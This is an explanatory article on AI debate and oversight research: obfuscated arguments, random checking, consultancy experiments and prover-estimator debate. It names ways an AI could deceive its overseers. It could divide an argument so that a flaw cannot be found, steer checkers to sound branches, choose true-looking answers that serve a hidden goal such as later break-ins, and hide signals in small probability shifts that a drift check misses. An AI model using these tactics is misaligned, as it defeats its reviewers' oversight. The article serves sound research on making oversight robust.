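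Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would let people learn anything an AI knows, such as which expected consequences led it to recommend a plan. They believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough for a reviewer to verify. Similarly, a human expert can be rightly 90% confident about far more questions than they could justify to a layperson, in a reasonable time, by an argument the layperson could check at every step. A reviewer who rejects every argument they can't check in full still has to decide those questions, and may end up going by whether the answer sounds plausible, which is the habit researchers hoped debate would replace.

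A milder policy is to decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. Michael and colleagues suggest this as a fallback when debates become too confusing to judge, and acknowledge that it gives up some of the power of the original proposal. In that proposal, by Irving and colleagues, one flaw is enough to defeat an argument, however many points the opponent has made. This rule lets a debate follow "a single line of most contentious points" instead of the whole tree, but it works only if a checker's failure to find a flaw is good evidence that there is none, which is not true of obfuscated arguments.

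### How many steps would a reviewer have to check?

Instead of rejecting long arguments outright, the reviewer could check some steps at random. Let f be the share of steps that are wrong and m the number of steps the reviewer checks. Each check misses the wrong steps with probability 1 − f, so all m checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^m. The chance of finding at least one wrong step is therefore

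1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 3 million |

At a minute per step, 29 checks take about half an hour and 3,000 take fifty hours. The formula applies only when the argument has many more steps than the reviewer checks. If it has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who never checks the same step twice must check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the error.

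Finding nothing wrong is also much weaker evidence against obfuscation when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the argument is obfuscated. If an obfuscated argument would have one wrong step in 1,000, checking 100 steps and finding them all correct lowers that probability only to 47.5%. If it would need one wrong step in ten, 29 correct steps lower the probability to 4.5%.

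Barnes and Christiano concluded that reviewers can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. Such an argument is either small enough to search thoroughly or robust enough to be right unless many of its steps are wrong. For example, a conclusion that rests on hundreds of separate measurements is robust if it would hold unless a tenth of them were bad. Later work calls a version of this property stability. A long chain of deductions is not robust if a single wrong step would invalidate it.

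Small doubts compound here too. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the author would have to be about 99.995% sure of each step, and nobody can tell 99.995% from 99.9% after spending a minute on a step.

For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. This rule doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because 99.9% can be the right confidence for each of its leaves. The author and the checker can agree on every figure and still disagree completely about the conclusion.

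Random checks can also lead reviewers to reject sound arguments by mistake. A reviewer who wrongly faults one correct step in a hundred will find a supposed flaw in 63% of sound arguments after 100 checks of each. These errors may matter even more when an AI learns from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some cases each wrong verdict can lead the learner to give several wrong answers, so the AI may be wrong much more often than its judge.

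Li and colleagues prove that choosing the order of checking carefully can't help much when the checker has only the reviewer's verdicts on leaves to go on. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument tree and use earlier verdicts to choose each leaf. In a conjunctive tree with ten levels of four-way splits and 1,048,576 leaves, the checker needs verdicts on at least 944,000 leaves to be right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false. The theorem shows that sound and obfuscated arguments are hard to tell apart, but only for a checker who starts with no idea which leaves are likely to be false. A checker with some sense of where mistakes lie could do better.

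### What can debaters with limited computing power establish?

The 2018 theorem showed that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE in front of a quick judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who may be lying, gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and can use randomness to decide what to check. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if some proof will very probably convince Arthur when the answer is yes, and no proof is likely to convince him when the answer is no. MA is much like NP, except that the check may use randomness and may occasionally go wrong. The proof can only be polynomially long, whereas the argument tree behind a PSPACE question can be exponentially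 large.

In practice, debaters can establish roughly the claims they have enough computing power to verify themselves, which may still be many. Debate could let people rely on arguments too long for anyone to read unaided, but Barnes and Christiano thought those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. A developer who could run a million checks per question could cover nearly every leaf of the ten-level tree, but the same tree with twenty levels has about 1.1 trillion leaves.

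Lechner and colleagues doubt the promise of PSPACE for a reason unrelated to obfuscation. They cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard classical or quantum model of computing can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. If that is right, even a vastly superhuman AI probably won't solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When an AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. The AI's advantage over people would then lie mostly in what it has learned from examples. An expert's intuition also comes from examples, and this kind of knowledge is the hardest to turn into steps a layperson can check.

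### Does the trouble go away without an opponent?

Iterated amplification, another proposal for supervising AI on problems too hard for people, also breaks problems into parts but has no opposing debaters. A person answers a hard question by asking an AI easier subquestions and combining its answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved AI to tackle harder questions. On AXRP, Barnes described the ideal answer as what a person would say if they could pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who could do the same, and so on.

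When a reader of the 2020 post asked how obfuscated arguments affect this method, Barnes answered that the equivalent is splitting a question into subquestions that include some the AI can't answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, so they split the numbers below it into a million ranges and ask the AI whether each contains a factor. The AI's best guess is "no" every time, which is right for at least 999,998 of the ranges, but the person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. They would get the right answer by asking instead whether the fast primality test finds the number composite and whether the test is reliable.

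Barnes argued that people can't always tell a bad split with a wrong answer from a good split with a right one unless they unpack the whole tree. This can happen even if nobody lies. In a debate, someone has a reason to say the conclusion is wrong, but here the person only gets a confident answer supported by subanswers that nearly all hold up.

### A standard for any shortcut

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) turned this concern into a condition that a developer would have to meet. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the AI through debate to give honest answers, but cannot directly check whether they are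 true.

The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would take far too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument, follows every branch to the end and asks a simulated human judge about every leaf. The developer must show that, once training has worked, debate gives the same answers M would give if its workings were slightly disturbed. The developer must also show that M's answers are true in most cases, even with such disturbances.

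An obfuscated argument breaks the match between debate and M. M opens every leaf, so it would open the false one, while a debate that follows one path would almost certainly miss it. A reviewer who rejected every long argument would also fail to match M, because they would reject true conclusions that M would accept. Buhl and colleagues consider this the lesser failure. They argue that a protocol can still be safe if it gives no answer to some questions, but that it isn't very useful if it gives no answer to a large share of the questions that matter.

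Even a perfect match would not guarantee the truth, because M has its own weaknesses. Judges who see only single leaves might never notice an author shifting the meaning of a term between branches, as in the iceberg debate. Buhl and colleagues hoped a forthcoming protocol would solve the obfuscation problem, but listed it among their open questions. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety along these lines. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise described how to avoid obfuscated arguments, and whether debate can be modified to do so, as "an area of active research."

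### Are such arguments rare, or can a reviewer recognise them?

If obfuscated arguments were rare, a reviewer could keep treating an unrefuted argument as sound. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes named this as one of two broad hopes for dealing with the problem. It might come true because dishonest authors can't construct such arguments for most claims, or because honest authors can usually do without long, fragile ones, perhaps since most of what an AI knows can be supported by a compact, robust argument.

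Barnes thought counterexamples to that last idea were easy to find. She mentioned one of Christiano's, unsupervised translation, in which an AI learns to translate without seeing any translated examples. The AI may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short argument that the translation is right. But she allowed that such cases might be relatively rare. She also thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

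Pfau suggested a way to test how often robust arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge does not see, and debate whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different, correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this test.

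The experiments so far don't show how rare the problem is. Irving agreed with Barnes that the experiments after the 2018 paper had been too weak to detect it. Barnes wanted fewer, deeper debates with well-trained judges, and wanted them to aim for very high reliability instead of a statistically significant gain over some baseline. The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported for human debates is encouraging but falls well short of that standard.

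Barnes also hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough to locate a flaw in it. In some arguments, such as the proof that the fast primality test works, the debaters would quickly see which branch a flaw was in. A reviewer who could identify such arguments could accept a long, fragile one when nobody finds a flaw in it. This would recover some of the true conclusions that a blanket rejection loses, but not those that have no argument people can understand.

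Such a protocol would have to measure what the checker would have noticed. To find out how good their tests are, software testers sometimes plant bugs and count how many the tests catch. A reviewer could likewise plant errors in copies of an argument and see whether the checker finds them. This might work for an author who makes ordinary mistakes, but an author who wants to deceive can put the real flaw in a kind of place where no errors were planted.

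A more direct option is to debate whether the argument looks suspicious, as a reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but doubted that debate could make much use of an expert's feeling that one approach is messier than another. A dishonest checker could also claim to have such a feeling about a sound argument, and the reviewer has no experience of their own to judge it by.

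## Does choosing what to expand defeat strategic authors, or only fallible ones?

Whether drill-down catches a false conclusion depends mostly on whether the checker can trace the flaw, and this is true of both lies and honest mistakes. The author's intent matters indirectly, because a strategic author can deliberately arrange the argument so that nobody can trace the flaw, which a fallible author wouldn't try to do. A strategic author can also pursue a private aim through steps that are all correct.

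Papers on debate mostly model one kind of dishonest opponent, so the division into cases below is an inference from their results. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### A slip the checker can trace

Suppose an AI agent has a plan for moving a company's customer records to a new database and claims that no record will be lost. It splits this claim into four subclaims, then each of those into four, and so on for five levels, which gives 1,024 leaves. One leaf is false because the plan copies records in batches of a thousand and skips the last batch if it isn't full. The agent wants the move to succeed and has overlooked this error.

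The checker has seen other migrations go wrong, and at each level it picks the branch containing the flaw 80% of the time. To reach the false leaf it has to choose correctly five times in a row, which happens in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of passes. In ten independent passes it reaches the leaf at least once with probability 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or 98%. After ten passes the reviewer has seen at most 200 subclaims and judged ten leaves. A checker that guesses is right one time in four at each level, so it reaches the false leaf in 0.1% of passes and has a 1% chance of finding it in ten.

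| Chance of picking the false branch at each level | Found in one pass | Found in ten passes | Passes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0.1% | 1% | about 3,070 |
| 40% | 1% | 10% | about 290 |
| 60% | 8% | 55% | about 37 |
| 80% | 33% | 98% | 8 |

The guesser needs three times as many passes as there are leaves, because random passes keep returning to leaves the reviewer has already judged, so reading the whole tree would be quicker. The rows in between show that "locatable" is a matter of degree. A company might well run 37 passes before it moves its customer records, but probably not 290.

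The 98% figure assumes that the reviewer rejects the plan if any pass turns up a false leaf. Under rules that decide the outcome with a single pass, the flawed plan would survive two times in three. The figure also assumes that the passes are independent. If the checker overlooks the right branch for some fixed reason, it will overlook it all ten times. This could easily happen when the checker is a copy of the author, because a copy knows as much as the author but may also share its mistakes, such as believing that the copying routine handles short batches.

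A fallible author makes the reviewer's job easier in other ways. The author can give a useful answer when asked which part of the plan they are least sure about, and will fix the skipped batch once the reviewer points it out.

### A liar facing an equally informed checker

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes an example of a strategic author from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses. Moses held no elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State, and a few key phrases in them gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and voted for these laws did not realise how much. Presumably they could have asked Moses to explain any clause, but they didn't know which one to ask about. The post's remedy is to involve an equally competent lawyer who opposes Moses and can go straight to the phrase that matters, however dull Moses has made it look.

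A theorem supports this for a setting in which the author writes out every step of a long computation, such as a review of all the studies on caffeine and learning. Some steps call for human judgment, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws. The checker points to one step that the author got wrong, and the reviewer judges only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. The honest side needs only slightly more computing than the task takes, even if the dishonest side uses far more. The theorem assumes that both the author and the checker can predict what a human would say about each step. Where that holds, a strategic author who plants a flaw does no better than a fallible author who makes one by accident.

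People don't play the game this well. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, both debaters had read the same story, so neither could hide a passage from the other, but reviewers still got 16% of the debates wrong. The researchers tagged the causes of these two dozen or so mistakes, often more than one for each. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the reviewer missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the reviewer stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters and better-trained reviewers to make fewer such mistakes, though they note that dishonest debaters would improve too.

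### An author who knows more than the checker

The theorem does not cover an author who knows things the checker doesn't. When a reader commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post that the assumption against hidden knowledge did not seem to appear anywhere, Irving replied that the paper includes it as a set of functions both debaters can call, though the word "heuristic" had dropped out of the final text. The researchers had for years taken it for granted that the two debaters had similar heuristics and computing power. Irving added that any guarantee of this kind needs some assurance that "B knows what A knows", where A is the author and B the checker. If the author is a stronger or very different model, it may make arguments that it can navigate but the checker cannot counter.

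An author with this advantage can make a checker do worse than guessing. If the author knows that the checker tends to open whatever looks complicated, the author can place the flaw in a branch that looks routine and surround it with sound branches that look difficult. If the checker then picks the false branch only 10% of the time at each level, it reaches the false leaf in one pass out of 100,000. Random guessing would find it about a hundred times as often.

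The reviewer can partly protect itself by sometimes choosing at random what to expand. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a version of this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If the reviewer reserves a fixed share of rounds for random draws from a complete list of things to check, those draws keep a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the author steers the other rounds. In a large tree with one flaw, though, that chance is no better than the guesser's.

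Letting the checker see the author's reasoning or context, as Irving recommends, helps far more. Suppose the author multiplied two large primes an hour ago and now claims that the product has no factor in some range. A checker who sees only the product would find this claim as hard to refute as the claims about RSA-2048, but one who can also read the author's working notes would find the factors there. Access to notes would not help with RSA-2048, because nobody's notes contain its factors. Sharing notes also works only if a strategic author has written down what it knows.

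### Questioning an expert with no checker present

A reviewer who questions only the author is in an even weaker position than a poorly informed checker, since the reviewer may know almost nothing about the subject. Researchers have studied this arrangement, called "consultancy", as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single expert defends one answer, which is right half the time, and the reviewer can ask questions before deciding.

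In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, reviewers averaged 74% accuracy, but human experts defending the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the reviewer had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. Careful questioning sometimes brought it out, but reviewers used an average of four rounds, compared with 2.7 in debates, and each extra round lowered their score. The average reviewer would have scored higher by answering "fifty-fifty" at the start and stopping. In the same study, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving reviewers, who were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

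Later AI advisers were harder to see through. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds with one or two AI systems. With a single adviser they could question, people's accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. With two AIs debating, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The single adviser still changed many people's answers. Of those who began with the right answer and met an adviser defending the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Of those who began with the wrong answer and met an adviser defending the right one, 75% changed their minds. People followed the adviser more often when it was right, but not often enough to improve accuracy overall.

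An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found similar results with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75% after a session with a single expert, a change well within chance. It rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate.

All these studies concern short questions with two possible answers, and none asked people to examine a long plan in increasing detail. They do show that, on average, being free to ask anything does not protect a reviewer against an expert who is paid or instructed to win.

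Zhang and colleagues work out what a lone reviewer would need for a guarantee. Their example is a conference organiser checking an AI's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser must write a complete list of the schedule's requirements, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap", so that the AI's answers can't change it. In each round the organiser draws a requirement at random and compares the AI's answer with fixed records. The organiser also needs a known limit on how often they make mistakes in these comparisons.

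Follow-up questions can help the organiser decide where to look, but the answers count as evidence only if they lead to a check with a known chance of exposing a conflict. Much of what reviewers do in practice doesn't meet this standard, because they ask about whatever seems odd and feel reassured by a good answer.

Even with all this in place, the guarantee can be expensive. If there are J requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, a schedule with one conflict passes a random check with probability at most 1 − c/J. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser needs n passed checks, where

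(1 − c/J)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, n is 332. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a budget of 20 rounds. An organiser who went through the whole list twice would need 200 checks and, at the same error rate, would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

The limit on the organiser's mistakes is also harder to justify for a strategic author than for a fallible one, because it has to hold even if every answer is accurate but the AI has worded the answers to make the comparison difficult. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate from a group of test participants doesn't establish that it holds in this case. Nobody has yet tested whether people can do such checks reliably enough.

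### A flaw that nobody can find

In ordinary drill-down, the reviewer or checker decides what to open, but the author decides how to divide the argument. The organiser's list takes that decision away from the author. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace obfuscated arguments to the author's control over how the argument is divided.

In the earlier example, a program sometimes charges a customer twice. Suppose this time that the fault is in the code for resending payments and affects one of 1,024 accounts. The author could divide the claim "no customer is ever charged twice" by parts of the program: card handling, resending, refunds and record-keeping. The checker knows that resending code often goes wrong, so it picks the right branch most of the time. The author could instead divide the claim by account number, starting with "no customer among accounts 1 to 256 is ever charged twice". Five four-way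 splits lead to a single account. Knowing that resending code often goes wrong doesn't help the checker choose between accounts, so it has to guess.

Both versions have the same program, fault and checker, and in both the checker chooses what to open. If the checker's hunches about code are right 80% of the time, changing how the claim is divided cuts the checker's chance of success in ten passes from 98% to 1%. The author doesn't need to know which account is affected. Dividing a claim by account number doesn't look suspicious either, since many honest test reports are divided that way.

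If the checker ignored the author's tree and argued separately that the resending code looks wrong, the reviewer would have to weigh two whole arguments, as in the water-pipe debate. The reviewer could instead insist on a division by parts of the program. That works here because such a division exists and the checker has useful hunches about it. Nobody knows of a division that would help with the factors of RSA-2048.

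In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the theorem that protects an equally informed checker allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer to each step, while the extended model also allows "I don't know". The author can then build an argument from steps to which both debaters' honest answer is "I don't know", and assert a definite answer to every one. If exactly one of those answers is wrong, the checker has to go through them all, so drill-down no longer reduces the work.

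Fallible authors produce flaws like this too. A programmer or AI agent who only wants to finish the job may submit a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant function. Even if the function has many bugs, no part of it has a separate purpose, so a claim like "lines 200 to 240 are correct" gives the reviewer nothing definite to check. A fallible author is then as dangerous as a strategic one, because the reviewer can't trace the flaw in either case.

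The author's motive matters again when the reviewer objects. If the reviewer asks a fallible author to break the function into small, separately tested pieces, the author will probably try to do it well, and the reviewer can then locate the bugs. A strategic author can appear to comply while choosing pieces that are no easier to search. Training could also blur this difference. If reviewers tend to approve tangled changes because they find nothing wrong with them, and a developer uses those approvals as rewards, an AI could learn to write tangled changes without planning to deceive anyone. Barnes hopes for a protocol that recognises when debaters could trace a flaw, which is attractive partly because it would not require judging the author's intentions.

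### Steps that are all acceptable

A strategic author may not need a false claim at all. Suppose five hosting companies could all store the customer records adequately, and the agent always recommends the one whose systems it could later break into. The claim "This company meets the requirements" is true, and so is every claim beneath it, so the reviewer could open all 1,024 leaves and find nothing wrong.

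*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. In its example, an AI gives open-ended advice on which experiments to run next. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. More generally, many answers score about equally well, and the author chooses among them to serve a hidden goal or pass on hidden information. The harm can build up over many answers, even if no single answer does serious harm.

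Pfau and Irving propose a game to take this freedom away. Before seeing the author's answer, the checker secretly picks a property, such as "uses company C". If the answer lacks the property, the author wins. If the answer has it, the checker wins by producing an answer that scores about as well without it. An agent that always recommends company C loses whenever the checker picks that property. If both sides had unlimited computing power, the author would do best to pick at random, with equal odds, from all the answers that score well, so company C would come up one time in five. For a short list, the reviewer could get the same effect by asking for every adequate company and drawing one at random, although the agent would still decide which companies to list.

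The safety of choosing evenly among an author's possible answers depends on how many of them are harmless. Pfau and Irving assume that near every harmful answer there is a harmless one that scores about as well, which guarantees that at least half of the author's answers are harmless. A commenter thought this ruined the idea, since the game might push even a well-meaning author into harmful choices half the time. The reply was that harmless answers would normally be far more numerous, and that the main purpose was to stop an author from pushing many separate answers towards the same hidden goal. The person replying conceded that the game would probably not keep the total risk near zero in a case such as hidden backdoors in code.

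Another commenter argued that failing to mention an overlooked problem is simply giving worse advice, because a person comparing two answers would prefer the one that pointed it out. This suggests that drill-down could help again if the author had to claim that its advice is the best available, rather than merely sound. The omission would then make the claim false, and the checker could attack it. The same commenter allowed that some problems may be too subtle for people to recognise even with an excellent explanation. Requiring the author to claim its advice is the best also makes the argument longer, since the author must compare its choice with all the alternatives.

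Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that some of this freedom remains even when a checker can challenge every step. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. The author proves that it is, but chooses evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The reviewer reaches the correct verdict but also comes away with a belief about the cause, which nobody was debating.

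Their mathematical version uses a debate in which the author states a probability for each step. The checker makes its own estimate and stops the debate if the two differ by 1/(2d) or more, where d is a number, at least 150, that grows with how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in single steps. The rules have to allow some difference because both sides estimate from samples. The author uses this tolerance to signal which of two hidden hypotheses is true, shifting every probability slightly up for one and slightly down for the other. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), the author's chance of winning hardly changes. Over T rounds, the reviewer's information about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the reviewer can identify the hypothesis from the record.

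With d = 150, the shift has to stay below about 0.0004, and the signal would take roughly six million rounds to become clear. This channel therefore matters only in enormous debates. An author who picks evidence in ordinary language, as in the bridge example, has much more room, but the theorems don't measure how much.

Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. The checker can challenge the author for drift, which means giving probabilities that were too high or too low on average over the last W rounds. An author who shifts every number by 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most one time in 150, while an honest author who is right still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching shifts as small as 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 rounds, and a longer window means more work for the reviewer. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against steady shifts. An author who raised the numbers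 in some rounds and lowered them in others, following a prearranged pattern, would show no drift on average and pass the check.

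## Does it help if the author chooses what to expand and the checker only states its doubts?

It helps because the checker no longer has to find the flaw, which obfuscation makes impossible. In most of the debates described so far, a checker that distrusted an argument had to pick a claim to attack, and it lost if that claim was true. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed in response, the checker only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The author then has to pick a claim and show that the checker's probability for it is wrong. When nobody can find the flaw, the best available estimate spreads doubt evenly over the claims, and an author who challenges it gains nothing on average.

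Code reviewers sometimes work like this. Spotting a bug by reading code is hard, but an experienced reviewer often has a sense of where bugs are likely and asks for tests of those parts. Good tests remove the doubt. If the code has a flaw that its author can't find either, the author can't show that the doubt was unreasonable.

### What happens in a round?

Suppose the author is an AI agent that has written a payment program and claims that none of a shop's 64 customers paid twice for the same order. The shop received one more payment than it had orders, so the author and the checker both know the claim is false, but neither knows which customer paid twice. The debate opens with the author's answer, "nobody paid twice", and the checker's probability that this is true, 0%. Each round then has five steps.

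1. The author says whether the checker's probability for the claim under dispute is too low, too high or about right.
2. The author splits the claim into subclaims. Here there are four: nobody among customers 1 to 16 paid twice, nobody among customers 17 to 32 did, and so on.
3. The checker gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims, which means a probability for every combination of true and false. Four subclaims have 16 combinations. The checker knows that exactly one subclaim is false, so it gives 25% to each of the four combinations with one false subclaim and 0% to the other twelve.
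4. A trusted random source picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a simple rule that everyone agreed on beforehand works out whether the claim would be true if that combination were the real one. The author gains or loses a reward depending on the result.
5. The author chooses one subclaim to pursue. It becomes the claim under dispute in the next round, and the checker has to stand by the probability it gave.

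After three rounds the dispute is about a single customer, and the reviewer looks at that customer's account. If this last step requires anything more from the author, such as a piece of the underlying proof, a copy of the author that has not seen the debate supplies it, much like the saved copies in Barnes's cross-examination.

### How much can the author win?

In round k, the author receives

r^k × a × (m − p),

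and the checker receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The rounds count down, so k starts at d, the number of times the author will split a claim, and reaches 0 when the reviewer judges the last claim. The number a is 1 if the author called the checker's probability too low, −1 if the author called it too high, and 0 if the author called it about right. The checker's probability for the claim under dispute is p. The value of m is 1 if the random combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't, and at the last step m is the reviewer's own verdict. The author therefore profits from a round only by correctly predicting the direction in which the checker's earlier probability will turn out to be wrong.

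The reward ratio r is less than 1, so r^k is smallest in the first round. In the corrected version of the proof, r is 1/ρ, where ρ is the stability measure. When a claim splits into four subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 4 and r is ¼.

The author can also earn a small opening reward of r^(d+1), which is 1/256 in the example. The random source draws "true" or "false" according to the checker's opening probability, and the author gets the reward if the draw matches the author's answer.

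| | Weight of the reward | Claim under dispute | Checker's probability for it | Checker's probability for each subclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round (k = 3) | 1/64 | none of 64 customers paid twice | 0% | 75% |
| Second round (k = 2) | 1/16 | none of 16 customers did | 75% | 93.75% |
| Third round (k = 1) | 1/4 | none of 4 customers did | 93.75% | 98.44% |
| Reviewer's verdict (k = 0) | 1 | one customer did not | 98.44% | |

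To defend its false claim, the agent calls the checker's 0% too low in the first round. But every combination the random source can pick contains a false subclaim, so m and p are both 0 and the agent gets nothing. It pursues customers 17 to 32, whom the checker has given a 75% chance of being in order. In the three cases out of four where they are in order, the checker's figure is too low by 1/4. In the second round the checker gives 75% to the combination in which all four smaller groups are in order and 6.25% to each combination with one bad group. If the group the agent chooses next is also in order, the checker is off by 1/16, and at the last step by 1/64.

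The reviewer then looks at the account. In 63 debates out of 64, that customer paid once, and an author who said that 98.44% was too low receives 1/64. In the remaining debate, the reviewer checks the customer who paid twice, and the author loses 63/64. The average reward is exactly zero, and it stays zero if the author calls the figure too high, because that only swaps the signs. If the agent had admitted at the start that somebody paid twice, its answer would have agreed with the checker's 0%, and it would have received the opening reward of 1/256. That reward is small but positive, so training on these rewards would favour the admission.

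The example works only because the checker can give a joint distribution. Suppose it had to give four separate estimates, which the rules treated as independent. Its honest estimate for each group is 75%, which would imply a 0.75⁴, or 32%, chance that all four claims are true, even though the checker has just said 0%. The author, who called 0% too low, would then get 0.32/64, or about 0.005, on average in the first round. That is more than the 0.004 it could get for telling the truth, so it would do better by lying. Lowering the four estimates wouldn't solve the problem. To bring the implied chance down to 5%, the checker would have to rate each group at about 47%, and the author could then pursue any group and say, usually correctly, that 47% was too low.

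### Why do later rounds weigh more?

The weights are there to stop a dishonest checker. Suppose every customer paid once, the shop's accounts balance, and the agent says so. The checker still insists that the probability is 0%, and gives the same figures as before at every step. Like the obfuscator, it spreads one large false doubt over 64 customers, so by the last step it is wrong by only 1/64.

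If every round had the same weight, denying a true conclusion would work very well for the checker. It would keep the author from a full opening reward of 1 and lose only 1/64 when the reviewer found the account in order. With the increasing weights, the checker gains 1/256 from the denial and still loses 1/64, four times as much. The weight grows by a factor of four each round to offset the checker's error, which can shrink by the same factor.

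Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an author who tells the truth, can answer every subclaim and has a sufficiently sturdy argument receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever strategy the checker uses. The author says whether the checker's figures are too high or too low, and always expands the subclaim where the checker is most wrong. Eventually, either the checker gives a truthful figure that contradicts its earlier ones, or the reviewer's verdict contradicts them.

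### What does the soundness theorem promise?

The theorem puts a ceiling on what an author can earn with false answers. For any strategy the author might use, and any small margin η above zero, there is a checker such that

E[author's reward] < P(author's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

E is the average over the training questions and the random draws, and P is the share of those questions that the author answers correctly. In the payment example ρ is 4 and d is 3, so an author who is always right can expect at most 1/256 plus the margin, and one who is right 90% of the time can expect at most 0.9/256 plus the margin. This ceiling holds for any split the author chooses, including one that makes the flaw impossible to find, and whether or not the argument is sturdy.

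The proof depends on the author being unable to distinguish the checker's probabilities from the truth. Suppose the author sees a list of the four customer groups with one marked as bad. The list is either the real one or one drawn at random from the checker's distribution, and the author can't tell which because it doesn't know who paid twice. The author could sometimes tell if the checker had instead used four independent estimates of 75%, because 32% of the lists drawn from those would have no bad group and 26% would have two or more, so they couldn't be real.

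An author who could gain reward against the checker could also tell such lists apart, because the reward rule is itself a test of that kind. The proof uses this twice in each round. First it replaces the randomly drawn combination with the true one, which changes the author's average reward by at most a small amount δ. The reward then depends only on whether the author can predict which way the checker was wrong about the claim it chose in the previous round. If the author could gain more than δ on average this way, it would have a test that beat the previous round's probabilities, and the checker has already ruled out such tests. The author can therefore gain at most about 2δ per round. The only other reward is the opening one, which the same reasoning ties to how often the author's answer is right.

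The theorem captures the requirement that the checker knows what the author knows by letting the checker run the author as part of its own computation. Without this requirement, an agent in the payment example who secretly knew that customer 40 paid twice would steer every debate away from customers 33 to 48 and call the checker's figures too low. It would receive 1/64 every time, four times the reward for an honest answer.

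### What would such a checker cost?

The checker has to represent a probability for every combination of subclaims. With four subclaims there are 16 combinations, with ten there are 1,024, and with twenty there are more than a million. The proven bound on the checker's size grows at least as fast as the square of that number, so with twenty subclaims it includes a factor of about 1.1 trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the number of subclaims per round is small and doesn't grow for longer questions.

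Using fewer subclaims requires more rounds, and each round reduces the author's reward for an honest answer. In a conjunctive tree with ten levels of four-way splits, ρ is 4 and that reward is 1/4¹¹, or about one four-millionth of the largest amount at stake. The margin η must be smaller than this reward for the ceiling to be useful, and the bound on the checker's size grows with 1/η². Even in the payment example, a margin of 1% of the honest reward makes 1/η² about 655 million.

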